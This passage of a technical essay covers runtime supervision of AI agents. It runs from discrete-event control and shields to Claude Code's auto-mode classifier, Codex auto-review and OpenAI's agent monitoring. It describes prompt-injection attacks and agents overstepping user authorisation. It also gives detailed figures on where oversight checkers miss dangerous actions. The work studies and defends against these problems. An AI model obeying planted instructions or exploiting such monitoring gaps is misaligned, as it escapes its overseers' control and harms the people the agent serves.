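Whenever an uncontrollable event could follow a permitted beginning, adding that event must produce another permitted beginning. Otherwise, the system could reach a point where an event the supervisor cannot prevent breaks the rule.

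Suppose the shop forbids the bank to settle a refund above $42. The agent's request for payment is controllable, but once the bank has the request, the shop cannot stop the settlement. If K allows "request $50" but not "request $50, then settle", the condition fails. The supervisor has to refuse the request itself, so the check must come before the tool call.

Ramadge and Wonham show that when K is not controllable, it always has a largest controllable part, which restricts the system as little as possible. If the system has finitely many states, a program can compute this part. The program removes every state from which an uncontrollable event leads somewhere forbidden, and every state from which the system could never complete its task. It repeats this until nothing changes. If no states remain, no acceptable supervisor exists.

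They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door except one used by the cat. The animals must never share a room and must always be able to return to their starting rooms. In the computed solution, when either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other one in. Waiting until they are next to each other would be less strict, but by then it might be too late to keep them apart.

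Gu and Zhu apply the same computation to an agent that releases software. After the agent starts a release, an incident may lead the company to freeze all releases. If the release then completes by itself, it goes live during the freeze, and no check before the start could have predicted this. They find that the process needs a step after the start that the supervisor can refuse, such as a second phase. The shop could do the same with payments by creating each refund as pending and sending it to the bank only after a separate confirmation.

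The classical theory lets a supervisor disable events but not cause them. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) is part of newer work on supervisors that can also force events. The shop's supervisor can refuse a payment by disabling an event, but it would have to force an event to send an overdue email.

### Simplex and shields

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, lets engineers use a complex controller that they cannot fully verify. A decision module chooses between this controller, which normally runs the machine, and a much simpler one that the engineers have verified. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle, because its backup flight controller used the simpler control laws of the older 747.

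The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller will keep the machine within its limits. For some systems this is the set of states x with xᵀPx ≤ 1, where x lists quantities such as position and speed, and P is a matrix calculated from a model of the machine. If the complex controller's next command could take the machine out of the region, the simple controller takes over. The guarantee that the machine stays within its limits depends on the model of the machine, the simple controller and the decision module, but not on the complex controller.

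Shields apply a similar idea to agents that learn by trial and error, which will try dangerous actions unless something stops them. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues described a shield that either removes unsafe options before the agent chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. A program computes the shield in advance by treating the environment as an opponent and finding the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. This requires a model of the environment that includes every danger the rule covers.

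More recent systems extend shielding to language models. Xiao and colleagues describe Safety Chip, a 2024 system that converts temporal logic into restrictions on the actions of robots. Gu and Zhu's supervisor also resembles a shield, but its model covers only facts such as which approvals exist and how much budget remains. This makes the model much easier to write than one of everything a customer might say, but the guarantee does not cover harmful contents in a permitted email.

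### A fallback for emails and files

Simplex works well for a machine with a known safe state, such as an aircraft in level flight. An agent that sends emails and edits files has no such state, and doing nothing can also cause harm. If the supervisor stops the refund agent after the payment but before the email, the customer may think the shop has ignored her. If it stops an agent that is moving customer records between two files, some records may end up in both files or neither.

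The shop can still design a fallback for each point at which a session might stop. If the session stops before a payment, the fallback can leave the order unchanged and put the case in a staff queue. If it stops after a payment, the fallback can send a fixed confirmation with the order number and the amount. The software can also save a copy of each file before the agent starts and restore it if the agent cannot finish. Restoring a whole file may erase changes that staff have made in the meantime, so where possible the fallback should undo only the agent's edits.

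The safest email to send is often a fixed acknowledgement, such as "We have received your request, and a member of staff will reply by Thursday." This is safe only if staff will reply by then, so the fallback program should set the date using the queue's real waiting time. It should send no acknowledgement if the supervisor detects signs that the agent has the wrong address.

The shop can also borrow the idea of a recovery region. If customers must get an answer within 14 days and staff need up to three days to deal with a case, the supervisor should hand any open case to staff by day 11. This leaves them enough time to deal with it, which a refusal on day 14 would not. It does not guarantee that they will meet the deadline, but they have a good chance if the shop has planned its staffing properly.

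### AgentSpec's rules and results

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule includes the response to its violation. A rule has a trigger, a list of predicates to check and one or more enforcement actions. The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. If all the predicates are true, the rule counts as violated and the enforcement actions begin. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the predicate is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement action is to ask the user.

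AgentSpec's four enforcement actions are to stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or tell the language model about the violation and have it plan a correction. The predefined action can insert a missing step. For example, the shop could write a rule that checks, when the agent finishes, whether a refund still lacks a confirmation email and, if so, sends it. Having the model plan the correction is much weaker enforcement, because the same model proposed the action that broke the rule.

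Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars. For code, they used a benchmark of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and based the rules on its descriptions of the risks. They report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe runs. In their detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the rules flagged nothing. In those categories, the researchers found that the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for.

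The researchers themselves acted as the users who inspected flagged code. They judged 58 of the 333 programs harmless and let them run, including all 24 flagged programs in a category on unpacking untrusted data. An ordinary user might have found such cases harder to judge.

In the household tests, AgentSpec stopped the robot from carrying out any hazardous instructions. Without it, the robot carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the category. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet. The robot also completed fewer safe tasks with AgentSpec, 54.3% compared with 58.6% without it. In the driving tests, handwritten rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. Checking the rules took under three milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds per task for the code agent. Asking a user or a model takes longer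 than checking the rules.

A badly chosen response to a broken rule can itself be dangerous. When another vehicle is within ten metres, the handwritten collision rule increases the car's following distance and adjusts how it yields and overtakes. The collision rule written by a language model instead makes the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, which can cause an accident with the car behind. The model also wrote a household rule that banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

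### Reversible actions and a failed supervisor

The shop can be less strict about actions that it can undo. It can correct a wrong case label later, but it has to check a payment before the bank receives it. A delay can often make an action reversible for a while. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives the supervisor time to cancel one, and delaying deletions, as PocketOS's hosting provider normally did, gives the owner time to notice a mistake. The delay helps only if someone or something checks the action during that time.

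The same distinction helps to decide what should happen when the supervisor crashes. If the software lets calls through without a verdict, it "fails open", and if it refuses them, it "fails closed". Failing closed for every tool would stop the shop's customer service whenever the supervisor had a fault. The shop could choose separately for each tool:

| Tool | Can the shop undo the action? | If the call breaks a rule | If the supervisor is down |
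|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing changes, though the agent may see private data | Refuse | Allow, while the order system keeps a log |
| Check the refund policy | Yes, by cancelling the approval | Refuse | Allow |
| Issue a refund | Only while the payment is pending | Hold for staff | Refuse |
| Send an email | Only until the delay ends | Keep as a draft | Keep as a draft |

The system has to be built to fail closed. Gu and Zhu recommend that only a trusted program hold the passwords and keys that the tools need. If the agent has no key to the payment system, it cannot pay anyone while the supervisor is down. Schneider adds that the monitored program must not be able to write to the enforcer's memory or rules. Otherwise, an agent with access to the server could edit the $42 limit.

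A crash in the middle of a payment is harder to handle because the supervisor may have sent the refund to the bank but not yet recorded it. After a restart, its records would then show that the shop has paid nothing. Before the supervisor allows another refund, it should check the payment system to see whether the first one went through. Giving each refund a unique number also helps if the bank treats a second request with the same number as a repeat.

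Similar errors can occur without a crash when several agents work at once. If two agents each propose a $30 refund on the same order, and the supervisor checks both before recording either, both pass the check against the $42 limit even though they total $60. Gu and Zhu therefore require the supervisor to process calls and outside events one at a time.

They also have the supervisor stop allowing actions and call a person when it observes an event that its model does not permit, such as a bank's notice of a refund that the supervisor never allowed. The supervisor's record may then no longer match reality, which would make further verdicts unreliable. This protects only against events reported to the supervisor. If an important change might go unreported, the supervisor has to check for it before each action that depends on it.

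### Telling a blocked agent what went wrong

A useful refusal helps the agent find a permitted way to do its job. ContrAgent's refusals name the broken rule and, where possible, the step to take instead. Even so, on the healthcare tasks in SOPBench, the share of permitted tasks the agent completed fell from 90% to 83% with ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent, which could have tried again after a refusal but did not.

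Refusals can also reveal information. Gu and Zhu warn that an attacker's hidden instructions can make an agent try a protected action, learn something from the refusal, and pass it on through a permitted call. The reply "this card belongs to another customer" confirms a fact about that card, whereas "refunds must go to the card that paid" states only the shop's published procedure. An attacker who tries one card number after another can learn something even from a refusal with no explanation, so the shop should also limit the number of attempts.

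The number of refusals depends on where the supervisor intervenes, and the most permissive safe supervisor is not always the least disruptive. Gu and Zhu prove this with a small model, adapted here to the shop. The agent can issue a refund directly, or it can first open a manual payment form. Opening the form is harmless, but the form contains planted instructions to pay a stranger's card. The agent tries to open the form half the time. Once it is open, 90% of the agent's proposals are for the forbidden payment, and the rest complete a valid refund.

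A supervisor that allows every safe step lets the agent open the form and then refuses the forbidden payment. By Gu and Zhu's formulas, this produces an average of 4.5 refusals per session. A stricter supervisor that refuses to let the agent open the form produces one. If each session is limited to ten proposals, the agent fails to finish in 19% of sessions under the permissive supervisor and 0.1% under the strict one.

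These figures assume that the agent chooses again with the same probabilities after each refusal. Gu and Zhu note that a real agent may adapt, repeat the same call or give up. Both supervisors remain safe even if the probabilities are wrong, so the shop can use its own records to look for steps that often lead to repeated refusals and block those steps earlier.

### When repeated blocks should end the session

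A limit on refusals should leave room for honest mistakes. Suppose an agent that has forgotten a step has a 70% chance of correcting itself on each retry, regardless of earlier failures. Ending the session at the fourth refusal would then interrupt only about 3% of such agents, because an agent would have to fail three retries in a row after the first refusal. The shop would need to measure the true rate, because an agent that has misunderstood the message may well make the same mistake every time.

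The limit should also depend on the rule. An agent that calls the refund tool before the policy tool has probably just taken the steps in the wrong order. If it proposes a new card after the supervisor has refused one, the shop has reason to suspect an attack and could end the session at once. The supervisor should count refusals for each order as well as each session, or an attacker could get more attempts by starting a new conversation.

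Ending the session does not undo what the agent did earlier. In *The "big red button" is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz object that people may press an AI system's emergency stop button only after the system has caused harm. They argue that the button should be one back-up among several, and that tests of the system's decisions should continue while it operates. In the shop, staff who receive a stopped session should therefore check the actions the supervisor allowed as well as the one it blocked. If the agent tried to pay a stranger's card at step 9, a hidden instruction may already have influenced the email it sent at step 6.

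## Using a second AI model where fixed rules cannot decide

Suppose the shop lets its agent issue store credit instead of a refund, but only if the customer agrees. The agent offers credit for a broken kettle, and the customer replies, "I suppose credit is all right if the money would take weeks." Refunds take three days. A program that searches her message for "all right" would record consent and one that searches for "yes" would not, but neither would check her condition.

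### Procedural questions that depend on meaning

Whether this customer agreed is still a procedural question, because it concerns what she permitted, not whether credit is a fair remedy for a broken kettle. The trace contains her whole message, but a fixed test can't reliably decide whether she agreed, because that depends on what her sentence means. The shop can avoid the problem by sending her a link with one button for credit and another for money, and recording which one she presses. This works when the choices are few and known in advance, but not for a coding agent whose user types "clean up my old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code) and leaves the agent to work out which ones.

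People also find it hard to judge whether a user has authorised an action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a check in which three volunteers judged whether users had authorised each of 106 changes that an agent might make in office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes got no clear majority for yes or no. The majority answer matched the benchmark's answer key for 72 of the other 78. A supervisor that has to decide such questions therefore needs a way to ask the user, however good its model is.

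### The dispute over models in the decision path

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against written rules. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision record from March, rules out using a language model to allow or deny actions. Fixed rules are easier to test because they give the same verdict on the same action every time. They are also faster. The record estimates that model-based guards add tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) reports that 99% of the toolkit's decisions take under a tenth of a millisecond. Finally, a check that depends on an outside model stops working when that model's server goes down.

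Microsoft accepts the limitation that any interpretation of open text has to happen outside the decision path, for example when people draft the rules or review what a trial run would have blocked. Yu and colleagues take the same approach, using a language model only to translate the policy in advance. Microsoft may not fully separate interpretation from decisions, since its announcement also lists a "semantic intent classifier" in the policy engine without explaining how it works.

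Later tests support Microsoft's worries about testing and availability. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded three sets of decisions by Claude Code's model-based checker on the same 24 unauthorised actions, of which it approved 13, 10 and 16. The researchers also replaced the checker's model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all 197 requests that reached the slower of the checker's two stages. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so the number of unauthorised actions approved fell to one. But on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

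However, *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents its own rule-based supervisor, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A rule that searches for "all right" will misread the kettle customer every time. Because the error is consistent, it is easy to reproduce and fix, but the shop would have to keep adding phrases as long as customers kept using new ones.

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic added it because the alternatives were working badly. By default, Claude Code asked users before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. They could instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can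 reach, but they had to configure it for each new capability. They could also turn off the requests and let the agent do anything.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected on the day of the release that AI-based protection against planted instructions is inherently non-deterministic. Willison would rather have a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. That seems right for keeping an agent away from other people's servers. But if the agent has access to several branches, a sandbox can't determine which ones the user wanted to delete.

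OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines fixed rules with a second model. It runs in a sandbox, and the second model reviews actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The model reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of these rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security, their system "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", though in this sample the trade-off applied only to the roughly 7% of actions that the model reviewed.

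### How auto mode decides

Auto mode's original design sorts tool calls by how much harm they could do, so that most never need a model's attention:

| Step | Tool calls it handles | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and narrow exceptions set by the user | The call runs |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the user's project | The call runs, since the user can review the edit later |
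| 3 | Everything else, including commands and web requests | A fast filter answers "allow" or "block" |
| 4 | Calls that the fast filter would block | A slower check reasons about the call and decides |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed both checks in this design. In step 3 it produced a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. In step 4 it read the same material again but reasoned before answering. The first check used little compute but blocked too often, and the second removed most of the false alarms.

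This model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, follows a written procedure. It first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, including rules on destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. It then looks for an exception, and finally considers whether the user asked for the action. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An organisation can add its own rules in ordinary prose and list the systems it trusts.

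When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls in the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be. The whole task would look authorised to a classifier that has access only to the second agent's session. Auto mode therefore also checks the instruction as the first agent hands it over, when it is still possible to tell that the instruction was that agent's own choice.

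### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's other text and the tool results.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier because it could bias the classifier's decision. An agent trying to finish a task might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might allow it on that basis. The classifier also doesn't receive tool results, which makes it much harder for attackers to mislead, since the instructions they plant arrive mainly through those results. A separate program scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

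Anthropic also compared different inputs to the classifier. When the classifier received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of real cases of agents overstepping. With only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. As a compromise, Anthropic gave it user messages and tool calls.

The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where the things named in a command came from. If the agent cancels job 4812 on a shared computer, the command contains only the number. The job's owner may appear only in the result of an earlier query, which the classifier can't read. The classifier also can't tell whether the agent found the number in that result or made it up.

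Yang and colleagues measured how withholding tool results affects a checking model's decisions. They reconstructed a checking procedure from an open-source product and ran it with nine models, after telling the models exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel. The models approved 60% of the unauthorised cancellations when they could not see the tool results and 4% when they could. None of the results contained planted instructions, so the test measured the errors caused by withholding results but not the risk of including them.

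A supervisor can avoid much of this dilemma by looking up the facts itself. A coding supervisor can query the cluster for the owner of job 4812, just as the refund supervisor queries the payment system, and give the classifier only the owner's name. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes similar changes. The classifier now receives the current state of the code before a command that could discard unsaved work, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

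### Error rates and the typical miss

Anthropic tested the original design on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

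The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help. It is also the least certain figure, because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The figure from the artificial leaks is more precise, but it measures performance on a different and apparently easier problem.

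In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent prepares a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treats approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that was worth its side effects.

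A shop assistant told by a manager to "sort out the kettle complaint" could make the same mistake. The assistant might reasonably send a replacement but shouldn't assume permission to refund the customer's last six orders. The refund agent's numbered approvals prevent this mistake, but a classifier that reads ordinary conversation has no approval numbers to match.

As with the shop's refunds, even a low false alarm rate can make most blocks wrong when violations are rare. Suppose agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are dangerous. With a false negative rate of 17%, auto mode catches 83 of the dangerous calls. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 83 of its roughly 483 blocks, or about one in six, are correct.

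In general, if d is the share of calls that are dangerous, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are right is

d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

The result depends heavily on d, for which Anthropic gives no figure:

| Dangerous calls per 100,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
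| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic accepts the extra misses from the second check. If 100 calls were dangerous, the fast filter alone would catch about 93 of them but also block nearly 8,500 harmless calls, so only about one in 90 blocked calls would be dangerous.

Whether it is good enough for one in six blocks to be right depends on what happens after a block. In auto mode, a wrong block usually leads to one retry, because the agent reads the reason and finds another way. If every block went to the shop's staff instead, they would read 483 cases to find 83 real ones, and might soon approve them as automatically as Claude Code's users did. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode, though in its August 2026 comparison auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than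 human reviewers did.

### Requests that leave the limits open

The 52 real cases were accidents in otherwise ordinary work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) instead tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the target, the number of targets or the risk uncertain. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change.

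The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, a false negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the authorised actions. Ji and colleagues stress that the 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side in their test. Another model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

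Some unauthorised actions got through because the classifier never reviewed them. Auto mode allows a category of actions without review, and 93 of the 253 actions belonged to it. Such actions are usually routine and easy to reverse, but 51 of these 93 were unauthorised. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

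A supervisor's error rate on the actions it reviews can look good while consequential actions go unreviewed. Whether the supervisor uses fixed rules or a model, designers should also measure what share of consequential actions reach it. It is safer to decide what needs review by what an action can change than by which tool performs it. If the shop later gives its agent a second tool that can alter a customer's balance, the refund rules have to cover that tool from the first day.

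Ambiguous requests were the other part of the problem. Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Their checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions, respectively. Of 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only files that belong to that user, but the request doesn't include this limit.

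Ji and colleagues described their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. If Yang and colleagues are right, the high miss rates partly measure whether a checker can guess limits that nobody stated. This doesn't fully excuse the checkers, because Anthropic's own principle forbids anything the user has not authorised. A vague request should therefore lead to a question rather than a deletion.

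Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and software component it covered. They showed the checkers the same 143 actions again, along with authorised ones:

| Coding agent | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
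| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error, which adjusting a checker's caution rarely does. Switching Codex's checker to a stronger model while keeping the original requests did not help, and its misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84.

The agents also improved when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated. They proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. However, the sentences stating the limits came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would have to write them, and would sometimes forget the owner or name the wrong one.

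Stating the limits also reduces the need for a model. If a user writes that the agent may delete only files owned by Alex in the test environment, a fixed rule with access to the records can check every file's owner and environment. A model may still help turn the user's sentence into those two conditions, which the user can then confirm.

### Combining fixed rules with a model

A model-based check is easier to control if it answers one narrow question. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do, then decides whether to allow it. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of 84 unauthorised actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. For 15 of the 16 it approved, its written reasons mentioned that the action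 was reversible, limited or small.

The checker's answer to the procedural question was correct, but a judgement about harm then overrode it. A designer can prevent this by using the model only to evaluate a predicate in a fixed rule. In the kettle case, the shop could write "no store credit before the customer has agreed" in temporal logic, like the rule on refunds and approvals. The model would determine only whether "agreed" is true, based on the agent's offer and the customer's reply. If the result was "no" or "unsure", the enforcer would hold the credit, however little harm it might do, and send her the two buttons.

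Fixed rules and models also tend to make different mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) tested this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a supervisor should have blocked. A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the 560, and a model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 1.4% of the 560 (0.134 × 0.105). They both missed seven, or 1.3%. Two model judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 29, or 5.2%.

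A second model therefore added much less than the rules did, perhaps because the same cases were difficult for each model. The result is limited because nobody was trying to get past the checks, and the developers had tuned the rules on part of the same material. On 189 actions from an unfamiliar field, the rules missed 52.9% of those they should have blocked. The counts also treat an action as caught if a judge passed it to a person, which assumes that the person would stop it.

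Auto mode has since moved further towards such a combination. According to Anthropic's current documentation, fixed rules that deny an action or always require the user's approval run before the classifier, which can't override them. Some of the classifier's own rules hold whatever the user says, such as the one against sending private data outside the organisation. The user can lift others, but only by describing the exact action. For example, the user has to ask for something like "force-push this branch", because "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push. This requirement directly addresses the typical miss, but the classifier still has to apply it correctly, and the original instructions already contained a similar principle.

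Few of the refund agent's checks need a second model. Amounts, cards and approval numbers are fixed data, and using a model to check them would only add delay and errors, as the judge model did in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Whether a customer has agreed to store credit is one of the few questions where the shop might reasonably accept a model's slower and less predictable answer, because the question comes up rarely and the customer can settle any doubt herself.

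### Reviewing actions afterwards

A model can also review actions after they have happened. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. A monitoring model covers 99.9% of these agents' traffic, and the rest comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups that OpenAI was still working to connect. The model reads the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

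This arrangement avoids some of auto mode's compromises. The monitor has time to read everything and can detect patterns that develop over a whole session. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time without interrupting anyone's work. However, a review half an hour after the PocketOS deletion could only have let the recovery start sooner.

Designs also differ in their choice of model. OpenAI used its most capable model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, but whether the strongest model should do this job is disputed. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every incident employees had reported, and others they had not. Matching employee reports is a modest test, since employees report only what they notice.

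The shop could run a check before each payment and also review the day's sessions each night for mistakes the check missed, such as credit issued after a doubtful "all right". At 17 misses in every 100 dangerous actions, the check would leave some mistakes for the review to catch. Staff could reverse a wrongly issued credit the next morning, so catching this kind of mistake late is nearly as good as preventing it.

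The published error rates were mostly measured on agents that are trying to help. Anthropic tuned its classifier to agents that are overeager or honestly mistaken, and Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review should not count as protection against a scheming model. AI control also assumes that the supervised model may be uncooperative, and a miss rate measured on helpful agents is not evidence about uncooperative ones.

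## Supervising a system more capable than the supervisor

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a new model that understands contracts, software and people better than any of the staff do. The supervisor is still a small program with three states and a running total. There is a simple argument that it can no longer do its job:

1. To stop a wrong step, a supervisor must recognise that the step is wrong.
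2. A more capable agent takes steps that its supervisor cannot assess.
3. A supervisor must therefore be at least as capable as the agent.
4. A supervisor that capable needs a supervisor of its own.

A supervisor may easily be able to check whether an agent followed a procedure, even if it can't assess the agent's purpose. A time lock that keeps a bank vault shut until nine o'clock stops a burglar at midnight, although it can't tell a burglar from the bank's manager. Similarly, the shop's refund supervisor has to detect a missing approval, not a bad reason for paying. The argument that the shop needs an endless series of ever more capable supervisors assumes that each one must judge whether the agent's actions are wrong.

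The argument is much stronger where compliance itself is hard to check, as with a long change to complicated code. The last step partly applies to any supervisor, since someone has to check that even a small program works. But people can read and test a small program far more thoroughly than a large model.

### Requisite variety

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seem to support the argument. In the 1950s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response. Ashby assumed that if the regulator always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

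Suppose there are 12 disturbances and three responses. Each response can produce a particular outcome from only one disturbance, so at most three disturbances can end in the same outcome. At least four different outcomes therefore remain, however well the regulator plays. This is the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

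V is variety, the number of possibilities measured on a logarithmic scale. D is the disturbances, R is the regulator's responses, and E is the variables it protects. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs without any response, as a thick wall absorbs changes in temperature.

The refund agent can propose endless combinations of amount, card and order, while the supervisor can do little more than allow or block them. By Ashby's law this looks hopeless, but the shop's table breaks Ashby's assumption:

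| Agent proposes | If the supervisor allows it | If the supervisor blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| $38 with approval | The customer gets a valid refund | No payment |
| $38 without approval | The shop pays in breach of its rule | No payment |
| $50 with approval | The shop pays over its limit | No payment |
| $38 to a stranger's card | The shop loses $38 | No payment |

Preventing a breach requires much less of a supervisor than doing the agent's job well. Blocking leads to the same outcome whatever the agent proposed, so a single response removes all the variety. The law becomes relevant again if the shop wants the supervisor to turn each faulty proposal into the right refund for that customer, because the supervisor would then need many different responses and a way to choose among them.

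In a popular, stronger version of the law, a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it leaves out K. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

### The good regulator theorem

The other result has a title that sounds like the competence argument. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a system in situation s, a regulator that gives response r, and a function ψ(r, s) that determines the outcome. The situations occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

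The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some situation an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. So in any given situation, all of an optimal regulator's responses must lead to the same outcome. A designer can discard all but one of them without changing the outcome, which makes the response a function of the situation, h: S → R.

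In the theorem, a "model" is only such a function. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, though they call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

A supervisor that blocks every refund meets the conditions perfectly. The outcome is always "no payment", so the entropy is zero, and h assigns "block" to every situation. By the theorem's definitions, this supervisor is an optimal regulator and a model of the shop, although it contains no information about the shop and is useless to it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the researcher John Wentworth's suggestion that the theorem's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics.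 *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment, but keeps low entropy as the goal.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the idea with different definitions. An observer chooses a set of good states, and a regulator counts as good if there is some group of those states that the combined system never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as inputs arrive. These beliefs belong partly to the observer's description and may be trivial. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

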